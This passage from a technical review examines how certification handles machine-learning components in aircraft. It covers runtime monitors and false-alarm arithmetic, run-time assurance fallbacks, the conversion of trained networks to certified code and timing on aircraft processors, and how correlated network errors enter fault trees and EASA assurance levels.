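Four corners have eight image coordinates, while position and attitude together have six unknowns. Two independent combinations of the coordinates are therefore left over for checking. If the network's standard deviations are accurate, the sum of the squared disagreements, each divided by its variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. It exceeds 9.2 in only 1 per cent of normal cases, so a monitor with that threshold would have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. (The algorithm printed in the paper applies the threshold the wrong way round and would reject the best fits, but the text describes the test correctly.)

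In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the disagreement was large. When the team introduced the same error into all validation images, the results were clearly separate from the normal ones. But 184 metres is a very large error, and the team gives no detection rates for smaller ones. The validation images also came from a random split of the dataset, so many of them probably show runways that the network saw in training. The network's standard deviations may be less accurate on a new runway.

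The test cannot detect an error that looks like a different aircraft position. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners fit perfectly and the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. A bent camera mount shifts the corners together, which looks like a small change in the aircraft's attitude. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, their method cannot detect a fault when the errors of all the corners are perfectly correlated.

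Independent sensors could catch both faults. A satellite receiver would show that the aircraft was lined up with the wrong runway, and an inertial sensor would measure a different attitude from the one estimated with the bent camera. But errors in both sources limit what the comparison can detect. If the satellite position has a standard deviation of 5 metres and the camera position one of 2 metres, their difference has a standard deviation of 5.4 metres. With an alarm set at three standard deviations, camera errors of up to about 16 metres can go undetected. A more accurate satellite system would improve the check, but if it were accurate enough to land by, the aircraft would need the camera only as a backup.

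The second source can also share the component's weaknesses. The experimental system TaxiNet uses a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. Its monitor combines a separate computer-vision method with position and inertial sensors to detect large deviations. Torens and colleagues point out that the published account gives few details on how the monitor checks that its video is valid. Glare that hides the centreline from the network could also hide it from the other vision method. A second neural network would have the same problem, and if developers trained both networks on the same data, neither would have seen examples missing from that data.

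### Switching to a simpler controller

An envelope monitor checks whether the aircraft is heading for an unsafe state, regardless of the component's inputs or internal values. The industry standard ASTM F3269-21 describes this arrangement, called run-time assurance. A complex function, which may contain a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. A safety monitor tracks the effect of its commands, and if the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

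Some aircraft already use similar arrangements without machine learning. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a second controller on the Boeing 777, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's envelope. In the fighter-jet system Auto GCAS, the "complex function" is the human pilot. The system monitors the aircraft's path relative to the ground and takes over if a crash is imminent.

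The monitor has to switch while the recovery function can still succeed. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. It drifts outwards at speed *v*, the recovery function takes time *t* to act, and it can then slow the drift at rate *a*. The aircraft drifts a further

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*).

With *v* = 1 metre per second, *t* = 1 second and *a* = 0.5 metres per second squared, the extra distance is 2 metres, so the monitor has to switch within 8 metres of the centreline. At twice the drift speed, the extra distance is 6 metres and the monitor has to switch within 4 metres.

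*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to find such limits. Engineers can calculate the safe region before flight, or the aircraft's computer can repeatedly simulate what the recovery function would do from the current state. Some systems change the complex function's commands by the smallest amount that keeps the aircraft safe, instead of switching completely to the recovery function. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers one method for making these changes, control barrier functions, on the VISTA F-16 jet.

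Envelope monitoring can protect against any bad command, even one whose cause nobody foresaw, without a list of unusual inputs. It fails for perception because it depends on a trustworthy measurement of the aircraft's state. If the camera is the only source of position and the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centreline, the monitor will not detect the error, even as the aircraft rolls onto the grass.

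Researchers have therefore combined envelope monitoring with other checks. An early proposal, *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022), combines simulations at several levels of detail before flight with monitoring in flight. The monitoring uses reachability analysis and statistics to guard a learned decision-making model. At NASA, He and Schumann combined a camera-based centreline tracker with a monitor that accounts for conditions such as time of day, image blur and dirt. If performance deteriorates, the system switches to a different network or a conventional controller. The DLR drone study also extends the ASTM pattern to cover inputs, but its monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot.

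### What a 95 per cent monitor achieves

Suppose a component errs once in 1,000 uses and its monitor catches 95 per cent of the errors. The aircraft then acts on a wrong output in

10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

of uses, or once in 20,000. For this calculation, the 95 per cent has to apply to the errors that this component actually makes. A rate measured on images with tape over the lens would not do.

Now suppose that one error in ten comes from a condition that also defeats the monitor, such as glare in a camera that both use. If the monitor still catches 95 per cent of the other errors, the remaining error rate is

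10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 1.45 × 10⁻⁴,

almost three times as high. Even if the monitor caught all the other errors, the rate would only fall to 10⁻⁴. To reach 10⁻⁷ per use, the component and the monitor could share no more than one in 10,000 of the component's errors. If the monitor fails on every input where the component fails, the error rate stays at 10⁻³ and the monitor contributes only false alarms.

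Because the component is usually right, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. For example, if the component makes 1,000 errors in a million uses, a monitor might catch 950 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would also reject 9,990 of the 999,000 correct outputs, so 91 per cent of its 10,940 alarms would be false. For at least half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.1 per cent.

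The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate on availability depends on whether the rate applies to each approach or each camera frame. If it applies to each approach, an airline with 1,000 landings a day would have about ten needless rejections daily, each of which might mean a go-around. If it applies to each frame, an approach with 2,300 frames would produce 23 false alarms on average. Developers can require several rejected frames in a row before the system gives an alarm. Requiring three would reduce the false-alarm rate to one in a million if the frames were independent, which they are not. Waiting for more frames also delays the response to real errors.

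A crew that sees eleven alarms, ten of them false, has good reason to doubt the next one. In the DLR design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the past 30 seconds. At 15 frames per second and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the counter would average four or five rejections even when the network made no errors. The pilot can still look at the image, but this helps only if a person can see what the network missed.

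In collision avoidance, a false alarm from the monitor can be dangerous because it may remove a correct advisory seconds before two aircraft meet. Developers therefore cannot assume that rejecting an output is safe.

### What evidence does the monitor itself need?

If the developers cannot show that a learned component meets the required development assurance level, more of the safety claim depends on the monitor and the fallback. According to Torens and colleagues, a major gap in the ASTM approach is its lack of guidance on how these levels fit the architecture. The allocation of levels depends on the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Whatever the level, the monitor needs to be independent of the component. The DLR team ran the network and the monitors on the same onboard computer, which was adequate for measuring detection performance but would let a single hardware fault disable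 both.

Checks of simple limits are ordinary software, so developers can trace and test them in the usual way. Their code can still contain mistakes, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) is an experience report on making such monitoring software trustworthy. A neural network that detects unusual inputs is harder to justify. Christensen and colleagues left out such detectors when they derived an ODD from data, because each would need its own training and assurance, and even its own ODD.

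Developers also have to show how many errors the monitor catches, but a good component rarely errs. By the 3/*n* rule, a monitor has to catch about 60 independent errors without a miss to support a 95 per cent detection rate. If the component errs once in 1,000 uses, collecting those errors takes about 60,000 uses. Showing a detection rate of 99.99 per cent would take about 30,000 errors, or 30 million uses. Developers can create errors artificially, but the result then applies only to the kinds of fault they thought of.

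Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets an alarm threshold from past cases so that the miss rate stays below a chosen limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies it to a monitor that warns a test pilot before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. The researchers trained the monitor on ten datasets, each with 50 unsafe trajectories, and tested it on 500 trajectories, where the miss rates stayed below the chosen limits. The guarantee assumes that future unsafe cases resemble the recorded ones, so the method cannot make up for missing examples of failure. With 50 unsafe cases, the lowest miss rate it can usefully guarantee is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent.

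Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods which found that runtime monitoring addresses only some of an authority's objectives for a component.

### Reaction time and the end of a landing

A correct alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the fallback to work. The ASTM standard leaves developers to decide when to switch and at what thresholds. If the threshold is too close to the limit, the recovery function may run out of time. If it is too far from the limit, the system will switch needlessly, and near the threshold it may switch back and forth between the two functions.

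Developers can gain time by having the monitor predict a problem. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents monitors that predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD. This suits gradual changes, such as an aircraft drifting towards the edge of the approach cone, but not a sudden reflection on the runway, which comes without warning.

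The lower a landing aircraft gets, the less time there is to respond to an alarm. An airliner at 140 knots on a three-degree descent loses about 12 feet per second, so it is about 16 seconds from touchdown at 200 feet and only four at 50 feet. If an error in the camera system becomes detectable at 50 feet, and the monitor takes half a second to raise the alarm and the pilot two seconds to respond, the aircraft is at about 19 feet when the go-around begins. It keeps sinking until the added thrust and change of pitch take effect, so the wheels may touch the ground. That can be acceptable over the runway, but if the camera system has guided the aircraft to one side, the wheels may touch down on grass.

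Another guidance system could take over if the airport has an instrument landing system or the aircraft has sufficiently accurate satellite navigation. Camera-based guidance would be most valuable where neither is available. There the fallback is a pilot who can see the runway, but conditions that degrade the network's output, such as glare or haze, may also make it hard for the pilot to see.

An air taxi that can hover has other choices. Torens and colleagues suggest that it could wait and look again, fly to another landing site or ask a remote pilot for help. They warn that even a false alarm could become dangerous if these options run out, or if somebody deliberately triggers false alarms at several sites at once. Waiting also drains the battery, so a fallback that was safe on the first attempt may no longer be available by the third.

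Whether the component may resume control once conditions improve is also unsettled. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a policy that decides when to switch to the fallback, and in a flight simulator this policy outperformed one designed by engineers. But the study considered only recovery functions that end the flight's normal operation, and left the return to the original controller to future work. If a single rejected image disabled the component for the rest of the approach, even a low false-alarm rate would make it hard to rely on. But a component allowed to resume control immediately might do so just as the aircraft entered another patch of glare.

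Under its ODD, runway detection needs a fallback even when nothing goes wrong. The ODD extends to about 150 metres before the aiming point but requires the whole runway to be visible. On a long runway, the aiming point is usually at least 300 metres beyond the threshold. An aircraft 150 metres before the aiming point has therefore already crossed the threshold, and a forward-facing camera can no longer see the start of the runway. A monitor that enforced the written ODD would reject the detector's output before every touchdown, and something else would have to guide the aircraft from there.

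## Does the tested model behave the same on aircraft hardware?

Developers test the trained model on a workstation, but the version that runs on the aircraft, called the inference model, uses a different processor. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list the differences between these environments as an obstacle to certification in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. EASA expects applicants to identify every change made to the model after training and verify that it preserves the properties they established earlier. They must also set tolerances for differences between the two models' outputs and repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model.

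### From the training framework to the aircraft's processor

Developers build and train a network in a framework such as Keras or PyTorch. The conversion then takes several steps.

| Step | What can change | Evidence of equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Export to an exchange format | The meaning of an operation or setting | Same inputs through both versions, compared layer by layer |
| Graph optimisation | Merged or missing operations, points of rounding | The same comparison, plus new performance tests after pruning |
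| Reduced precision | Every weight and intermediate result | A justified error limit, checks for overflow, the full test set |
| Code generation | Order of additions, approximations of functions | Code review and tests, or a qualified generator |
| Compilation | Combined operations, precision of temporary results | Tests of the compiled program on the aircraft's processor |
| Execution | Timing, memory use, disturbance by other software | Timing analysis and tests on the complete equipment |

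If a network description leaves details open, different tools can implement them differently. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number formats and what happens when a result is out of range, the third adds the order of every addition and multiplication, and the fourth adds how the processor carries out and rounds each operation. Programs that match at all four levels produce outputs identical to the last bit. Matching a training framework this exactly would require reverse-engineering it, and frameworks change regularly, so Valot and colleagues accept small differences and limit their size.

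ONNX is a widely supported exchange format that describes a model's mathematics but sometimes omits critical details. It also doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range. For example, a signed eight-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127. If a program adds 1 to 127, the result may stay at 127 or wrap round to −128. Wrapping would turn the highest advisory score into the lowest.

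ONNX also keeps changing. By 2023 it had gone through 18 sets of operations, with 149 additions and 217 updates, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating properties to prove about networks, notes that ONNX still has no formal semantics, meaning an exact definition of what a model file computes. This lack affects proofs as well as code, because verification tools also read ONNX files. A working group called SONNX has started on a safety-related profile of ONNX that will define the operations more exactly. The work is laborious, but the methods are known, since *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) had already done similar work on another format, NNEF.

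Graph optimisation simplifies the calculation. If a layer computes *wx* + *b* and the next step multiplies the result by 3 and adds 1, a tool can replace both with (3*w*)*x* + (3*b* + 1). The formulas are equal, but the computer rounds at different points. EASA allows optimisations at this stage only if they do not affect behaviour. Developers must return to the learning phase to assess others, such as pruning (removing weights). EASA lists quantisation, the conversion to coarser numbers, as an optimisation that may affect behaviour, but it lists the choice of fixed-point arithmetic as a permitted one. Both round the network's numbers, so in practice whether an optimisation counts as affecting behaviour depends on the applicant's tolerances.

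### How rounding can change an advisory

Suppose two neurons output 1 and 2, and the network multiplies these values by weights to score a left and a right turn:

left = 0.544 × 1 + 0.344 × 2 = 1.232
right = 0.136 × 1 + 0.546 × 2 = 1.228

The left turn wins by 0.004. Now suppose the aircraft's version stores the weights to two decimal places:

left = 0.54 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.22
right = 0.14 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.24

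The system now advises a right turn, although neither score has changed by more than 0.012. The order reversed because the rounding happened before the final scores were computed, and its effects accumulated differently in the two sums. Rounding only the final scores could at most have made them equal.

If no score can change by more than ε, the winning advisory stays the same when its lead exceeds 2ε. In the example, a lead of more than 0.024 would have been enough. Developers can search their test data for cases with smaller leads and examine each one.

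Even with the same weights and number format, the order of additions can change the result. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits for its significant digits, so it cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice, one addition at a time, therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. Compilers can cause similar differences, because some processors have an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, and the compiler may or may not use it.

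The Safety Nets that Christensen and colleagues built for HCAS and VCAS use lookup tables that list the errors of particular networks running in particular arithmetic. If another processor reverses a near-tie between two outputs at a grid point, the table will not contain the correction. The developers can solve this by checking every grid point again on the aircraft's processor. At one millisecond per point, this would take 36 minutes for the 2.15 million points in HCAS and about ten hours for the 36.5 million in VCAS. EASA does not require a separate analysis of platform differences if applicants verify all the model's properties on the target platform. Developers of a runway detector cannot check every possible image, so they can repeat only the tests they have.

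### How much numerical error is acceptable?

Valot and colleagues use the performance requirements to set a limit on how much conversion may change a model's outputs. One of their examples is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average absolute error must be at most 0.07, and the trained model's is 0.053. If conversion never changes an output by more than the difference, 0.017, the inference model will also meet the requirement. They repeat the calculation for seven other performance measures and adopt the strictest limit, 0.008, which comes from *R*², a measure of how much of the variation in the true values the model explains.

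They then compared different versions with the trained model on 4,288 test inputs.

| Number format | Where it ran | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Avionics-type T1042 processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Intel server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | Intel server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Intel server | 0.002 | Yes |
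| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Intel server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | Intel server | 0.03 | No |

The limit of 0.008 is too high, though, because the formula for *R*² uses the trained model's average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose the trained model is 1 too high on one input and 1 too low on another, and conversion moves each output a further 0.1 in the wrong direction. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula allows for only 1.01. Using the average absolute error instead gives a valid bound and reduces the limit for the weight estimator to about 0.003. FP16 is then borderline, while the version on the T1042 still passes by a factor of several thousand.

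The comparison also covers only the inputs tested. By the 3/*n* rule, 4,288 independent inputs with no violation support a claim that at most 0.07 per cent of inputs exceed the limit, but samples from the same flight are not independent. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the limit to future work and doubt that the ordinary test set is always enough to verify an implementation.

For small networks in 32-bit arithmetic, standard error analysis can prove a useful limit on rounding error. Each rounding changes a result by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value, so the error in a sum of 100 products is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁶ of their combined size. A layer in an image network may add 4,608 products, nine from each of 512 channels. In FP16, where each rounding can change a result by 0.05 per cent, the same analysis gives a limit of more than twice the products' combined size. Real errors are far smaller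 because they partly cancel, but there is no accepted way to prove a useful limit for every image a large, low-precision network may receive. EASA expects that applicants will need formal methods or other specific methods to show that conversion preserves a model's properties, but it does not say which would be sufficient.

### Generating code that an assessor can check

ACETONE, a tool from the French research centre ONERA and its partners, turns a trained network into C code designed for certification. It translates each layer into plain loops with a fixed number of repetitions and reserves all the memory in advance. An assessor can read the loops and compare them with the network description, as for any other airborne software. Valot and colleagues used ACETONE and another generator, onnx2c, to produce code for a small network that estimates loads on a helicopter. On the T1042, both programs'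 outputs differed from the trained model's by at most 0.0000007. The researchers had switched off the compiler's optimisations, which makes the code easier to check but usually slower.

These generators support only some kinds of network. None that the team considered could handle the weight estimator, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The team rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated the code from there. Even for supported networks, the team always had to adapt the exported ONNX file before a generator would accept it.

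Each tool in the chain can introduce an error. If developers rely on a tool's output without checking it, they have to qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that it is reliable for that purpose. EASA applies the same principle to the training environment, which needs qualification if the applicant claims credit for it. Qualifying a training framework or an ONNX exporter would be expensive, and a new version could require more work. Qualifying a tool and checking its output are both established practice, but checking is usually easier. For example, a small program can compare every weight in the C code with the original file, and that program is much easier to qualify than the exporter.

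### How long can the calculation take?

One HCAS network needs about 20,800 multiplications. A workstation that performs several billion per second can finish them in microseconds, and the system needs only one advisory per second. The workstation timings that Christensen and colleagues report for their Safety Nets help compare designs, but they don't show how fast those designs would run on an aircraft computer.

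An applicant for certification needs the worst-case execution time (WCET), a limit on running time that the program never exceeds on the target processor. It has to allow for the slowest path through the code, delays when data is not in the processor's fast memory, and interruptions by other software. A Safety Net also has to search its lookup table, but the search time is easy to bound because a binary search of the roughly 90,000 sorted entries per VCAS network needs at most 17 comparisons.

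Neural networks are convenient for timing analysis because they usually perform the same operations for every input. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) presented an early tool that converts Keras networks into C code suited to it. Finding the worst-case execution time (WCET) is routine on a single-core processor that the analysis tools support.

On multicore processors, the cores share memory and can delay one another. Suppose a layer fetches data from shared memory a million times, and each of three other cores can delay every fetch by 50 nanoseconds. The layer could take 0.15 seconds longer than it would running alone, even if its code is unchanged.

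*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's layers among cores according to a fixed schedule. When one core needs another's result, it waits for a flag in shared memory. In a test on an image network in which some layers have four parallel branches, the estimated worst-case execution time fell by 46 per cent in the part with branches. It fell by only 8 per cent overall, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because two large early layers account for 83 per cent of the work and have no parallel branches. Each of the four cores computes these two layers itself, so the results don't have to be passed between cores.

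The team's analysis tool, OTAWA, does not support the processor they used, so these estimates are not limits for that processor. They analysed code compiled for a different one and added a margin for interference between cores, but did not derive that margin. They also measured the program on the four-core processor itself, where the gain was again 8 per cent overall but 31 per cent in the branched part. The cores interfered heavily while loading the input. A later layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine of the ten runs and far longer in the other. Measurements cannot replace analysis here, because ten runs below a limit show only that fewer than about 26 per cent of runs exceed it.

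EASA expects its existing guidance for multicore processors, AMC 20-193, to be suitable for learned components. Analysing interference between cores is difficult and expensive, but applicants know what they have to show.

### Why graphics processors are harder

Image networks usually run on graphics processors, which perform thousands of calculations in parallel. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* reports ten runs of one network on an NVIDIA graphics processor. The average time was 24.3 milliseconds, but individual runs took from 16.3 to 54.0. A camera taking 30 frames per second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, so the slowest run would be too late even though the average is within the limit. The program had no branches that depended on the data, so the variation came from the hardware. The running time of the first layer alone varied by only about 1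 per cent.

The paper describes these processors as black boxes whose worst-case execution time nobody can guarantee. EASA also says that its existing hardware guidance does not account for their complex interference and unpredictable internal scheduling, and that they will need separate guidance. Until that guidance exists, applicants have no accepted method for assuring these processors. A timer could be used to discard late results, but developers would still have to show how often this happens and that the aircraft can tolerate it.

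Existing guidance covers custom chips and programmable logic, so they may be an alternative. Ordinary processors may be too slow for camera images. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues measured 186 million cycles on four cores for the branched part of the network alone. At one billion cycles per second, that is 0.19 seconds, more than five camera frames. They recommend multicore processors for small and medium-sized networks and say that aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

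### What a new processor reopens

An aircraft may stay in service longer than its processors stay in production. When the platform changes, EASA requires an impact analysis. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant has to address again all the objectives for implementing and verifying the inference model, including those on conversion, timing, performance and robustness. The applicant can usually keep the evidence on data collection and training, but has to confirm again that the verification is complete. Updating the training framework means addressing the learning objectives again too, so it can require more new evidence than replacing the processor.

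## How do a component's errors count in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft?

An authority judges a missed image or a wrong advisory by its effect on the aircraft. Engineers work out that effect in a safety assessment that runs alongside development and follows ARP4761A, the companion guideline to ARP4754B.

### From a failed function to a fault tree

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, describes the steps of the safety assessment. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, listing the functions of the aircraft and of each system and asking how each function could fail. A function can be lost, as when a runway detector reports no runway and the crew can see that guidance has gone. It can also malfunction: if the detector reports a runway 30 metres to the left of the real one, guidance continues and leads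 the aircraft towards the grass. For each failure condition, the engineers describe the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the other occupants, usually in the most critical phase of flight, and assign a severity.

They then assess whether the proposed design can meet the resulting safety objectives, and derive requirements for each system and its parts. Once the system is built, they check it against those requirements. If the design changes, they may have to return to any earlier step.

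One method is a fault tree, which starts from a failure condition and works backwards to its causes. Suppose engineers class the loss of camera guidance during final approach as major because the crew has to go around with a much higher workload. The accepted rate is then below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Any one of three hardware failures could cause the loss: the camera (say 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour), the computer (10⁻⁶) or the power supply (5 × 10⁻⁷). The engineers add these rates and get 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. If there were two power supplies and guidance was lost only when both failed, they would multiply the two failure probabilities instead, provided that no single event could disable both. Engineers use common mode analysis to look for such events, for example an overheated equipment bay.

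In this example, 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour remains for all other causes, including the detector failing to find the runway.

### Random failures and design errors

If the detector were handwritten software, the fault tree would contain no number for its design errors. EASA explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random. The tree would cover the software's inputs and the computer that runs it. Engineers would deal with design errors through the assurance level and an architecture that can tolerate some of them.

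A learned component is hard to place in this scheme. In some respects, its errors are design errors. A network with fixed weights gives the same output each time it receives the same image on the same computer, so nothing in it fails at random. Its errors depend on which images it receives, so an error rate of 1 per cent describes the network under the conditions in which it was measured. Adding an identical spare, which protects against a broken power supply, doesn't protect against these errors because the copy makes all the same ones. Yet developers, who leave undiscovered software errors out of the calculation, cannot leave out a known error rate of 1 per cent.

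EASA therefore asks for both treatments. The component receives an assurance level and, where the safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant must also use the performance measurements to estimate conservatively how often each failure mode occurs. In EASA's example procedure, the applicant defines the failure modes, chooses metrics, adds a margin for generalisation and calculates how later processing changes the probability of failure. The applicant also looks for parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated. EASA warns that the measured errors are averages and acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more investigation.

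EASA points out that failure rates for ordinary components are often imprecise too, and that engineers already have to allow for this conservatively. Uncertainty that the numbers do not include is a harder problem. EASA distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, for instance when the training data lack part of the ODD. Applicants assess the effects of aleatory uncertainty at system level and address epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance. If nobody recorded landings on a wet runway in low sun, the measured error rate will not include the resulting errors, and neither will the fault tree.

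### From missed frames to flight hours

Suppose the detector misses the runway in 1 per cent of camera frames. Other software fills short gaps with estimates from earlier frames, so guidance disappears only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a given five consecutive frames is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. If the detector always misses either all five or none, the chance is 10⁻², which is 100 million times higher.

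Neither figure is a rate per flight hour. An approach has about 2,300 frames, and a run of misses could begin at almost any of them. If misses are independent, a run of five or more therefore occurs in about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches. If the average flight lasts two hours and includes one approach, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, well below the 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ that remained in the fault tree.

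The result is sensitive to the error rate even if the errors are independent. After a test on 10,000 independent images, a cautious engineer would add the margin of 1.2 percentage points to the 1 per cent error rate and calculate with 2.2 per cent. Because the calculation raises the error rate to the fifth power, the resulting probability is about 50 times higher.

Correlation has a much larger effect. Let *q* be the chance that the detector misses a frame when it has just missed the one before. In the simplest model, where only the previous frame matters, the expected number of gaps per approach is about

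2,300 × 0.01 × (1 − *q*) × *q*⁴.

Here 0.01 × (1 − *q*) is the chance that a new run of misses begins at a given frame, and *q*⁴ is the chance that the run lasts at least five frames.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (*q*) | Chance of missing five particular frames | Expected gaps per approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00000023 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0021 |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 |
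| 90% | 7 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 |

The detector misses 1 per cent of frames in every row. Raising *q* from 1 to 10 per cent makes gaps about 9,000 times more frequent, at about 10⁻³ per flight hour, which is 160 times the rate the fault tree allows. At *q* = 100 per cent, the detector misses every frame in one approach out of 100 and none in the others. Gaps are rarer than at 50 per cent, but each lasts the whole approach.

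Five frames take a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second, and a real system could probably bridge a longer gap. The permitted gap should depend on how far the aircraft can drift while flying on old information. A longer limit would cover many short gaps, but it would help little with glare that lasts ten seconds.

### Measuring how errors cluster

Developers can estimate *q* by running the detector on recorded approaches and counting how often one miss follows another, but *q* alone is not enough because it doesn't determine how many approaches have gaps. Suppose that 2 per cent of approaches have strong glare, and that the detector has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing each frame in those approaches and misses none in the rest. The average miss rate is again 1 per cent, *q* is 50 per cent, and the chance of missing five particular frames is the same as in the table. But the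 gaps now occur only in the 2 per cent of approaches with glare, whereas in the simple model with *q* = 50 per cent they affect about half of all approaches.

It is therefore better to count runs of misses directly. For each landing approach, developers can record how many runs occurred, how long they lasted, and the light and weather at the time. They can also measure how much more likely a miss is one, ten or 100 frames after another miss. A likelihood that stays high over a long interval suggests a lasting cause, such as glare or an unusual runway.

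The number of independent trials is still at most the number of approaches. To show that gaps stay within the remaining 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per two-hour flight, a team would need about 230,000 approaches without a gap. Extrapolating from shorter runs of misses would take fewer approaches, but it is risky because long runs may have a different cause. For example, brief sensor noise could produce runs of two, three and four misses, each a tenth as frequent as the next shorter length, while a worn runway produces a few very long runs that this pattern would not predict.

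Test data can also hide the clustering of errors. A set of unrelated images contains no sequences. Simulated approaches do contain sequences, but if the simulator adds new random noise to each frame, it breaks up the runs of misses that a steady patch of haze would cause in flight.

### Two networks instead of one

Engineers often use duplicate equipment to reduce the effect of hardware failures. If two networks each miss 1 per cent of frames and their errors are independent, they both miss the runway in 0.01 per cent. With a correlation ρ between their errors, the share is

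*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the miss rate of each network. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the share to 0.11 per cent, eleven times the independent value. Two identical networks that process the same image have a correlation of 1, so the second protects only against a fault in the first one's hardware.

Networks trained separately can still make the same errors, because similar training data can have the same gaps and labelling mistakes. Even if the networks share no data, their errors can coincide because some images are harder than others for any detector. In the glare example, suppose that each network misses half the frames in glare and that their misses within those approaches are unrelated. Both networks then miss the same 0.5 per cent of all frames, which is 50 times the rate obtained by multiplying their average miss rates.

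EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to take particular care that they get the expected improvement, for example by checking that the errors are uncorrelated. This check needs a lot of data, because two independent networks would miss the same image only about once in 10,000 images, and a test with 10,000 images would therefore contain only one joint miss on average. The test also has to include difficult conditions, because a test in clear weather could find no correlation between networks that both fail in glare. At the much lower rates that apply to hazardous failures, the check faces the difficulty that Butler and Finelli described for redundant software.

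Engineers also have to decide what happens when the networks disagree. If the system accepts a runway that either network reports, it misses fewer runways but can follow up to twice as many false ones. If it requires both networks to agree, it follows fewer false runways but loses guidance more often. Lost guidance and misleading guidance are separate failure conditions with separate fault trees, so adding a second network can lower the probability of one and raise the probability of the other.

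### Which assurance level does the component receive?

Dalla Corte explains that engineers may assign a lower assurance level to a part of ordinary equipment if the architecture uses independence, redundancy or monitoring to ensure that no single failure or development error can lead directly to the failure condition. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow such a reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system, so developers must apply the full rigour of the component's assigned level.

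Under Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, applicants should allocate assurance levels down to the learned component (the AI/ML constituent), and "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent contains the network and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. So if the constituent is at level C, developers cannot lower the network to level D on the grounds that a conventional filter in the same constituent checks its output. But EASA lets different constituents in one system have different levels, and the passage does not expressly rule out an ordinary reduction from the system's level to the constituent's.

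The difference could decide whether EASA considers an application, because EASA initially accepts no constituent that contains level A or B items. For example, a level B function such as collision avoidance might use separate conventional equipment to check the learned component. On the narrow reading, this architecture might justify level C for the learned component, which would bring it within EASA's initial limit. On Bezzecchi and colleagues' reading, the component would stay at level B and EASA would not accept it. Dalla Corte also takes the stricter view that this reduction is not yet allowed for AI-based systems. An applicant relying on the narrow reading would need EASA's agreement before designing the system around it.

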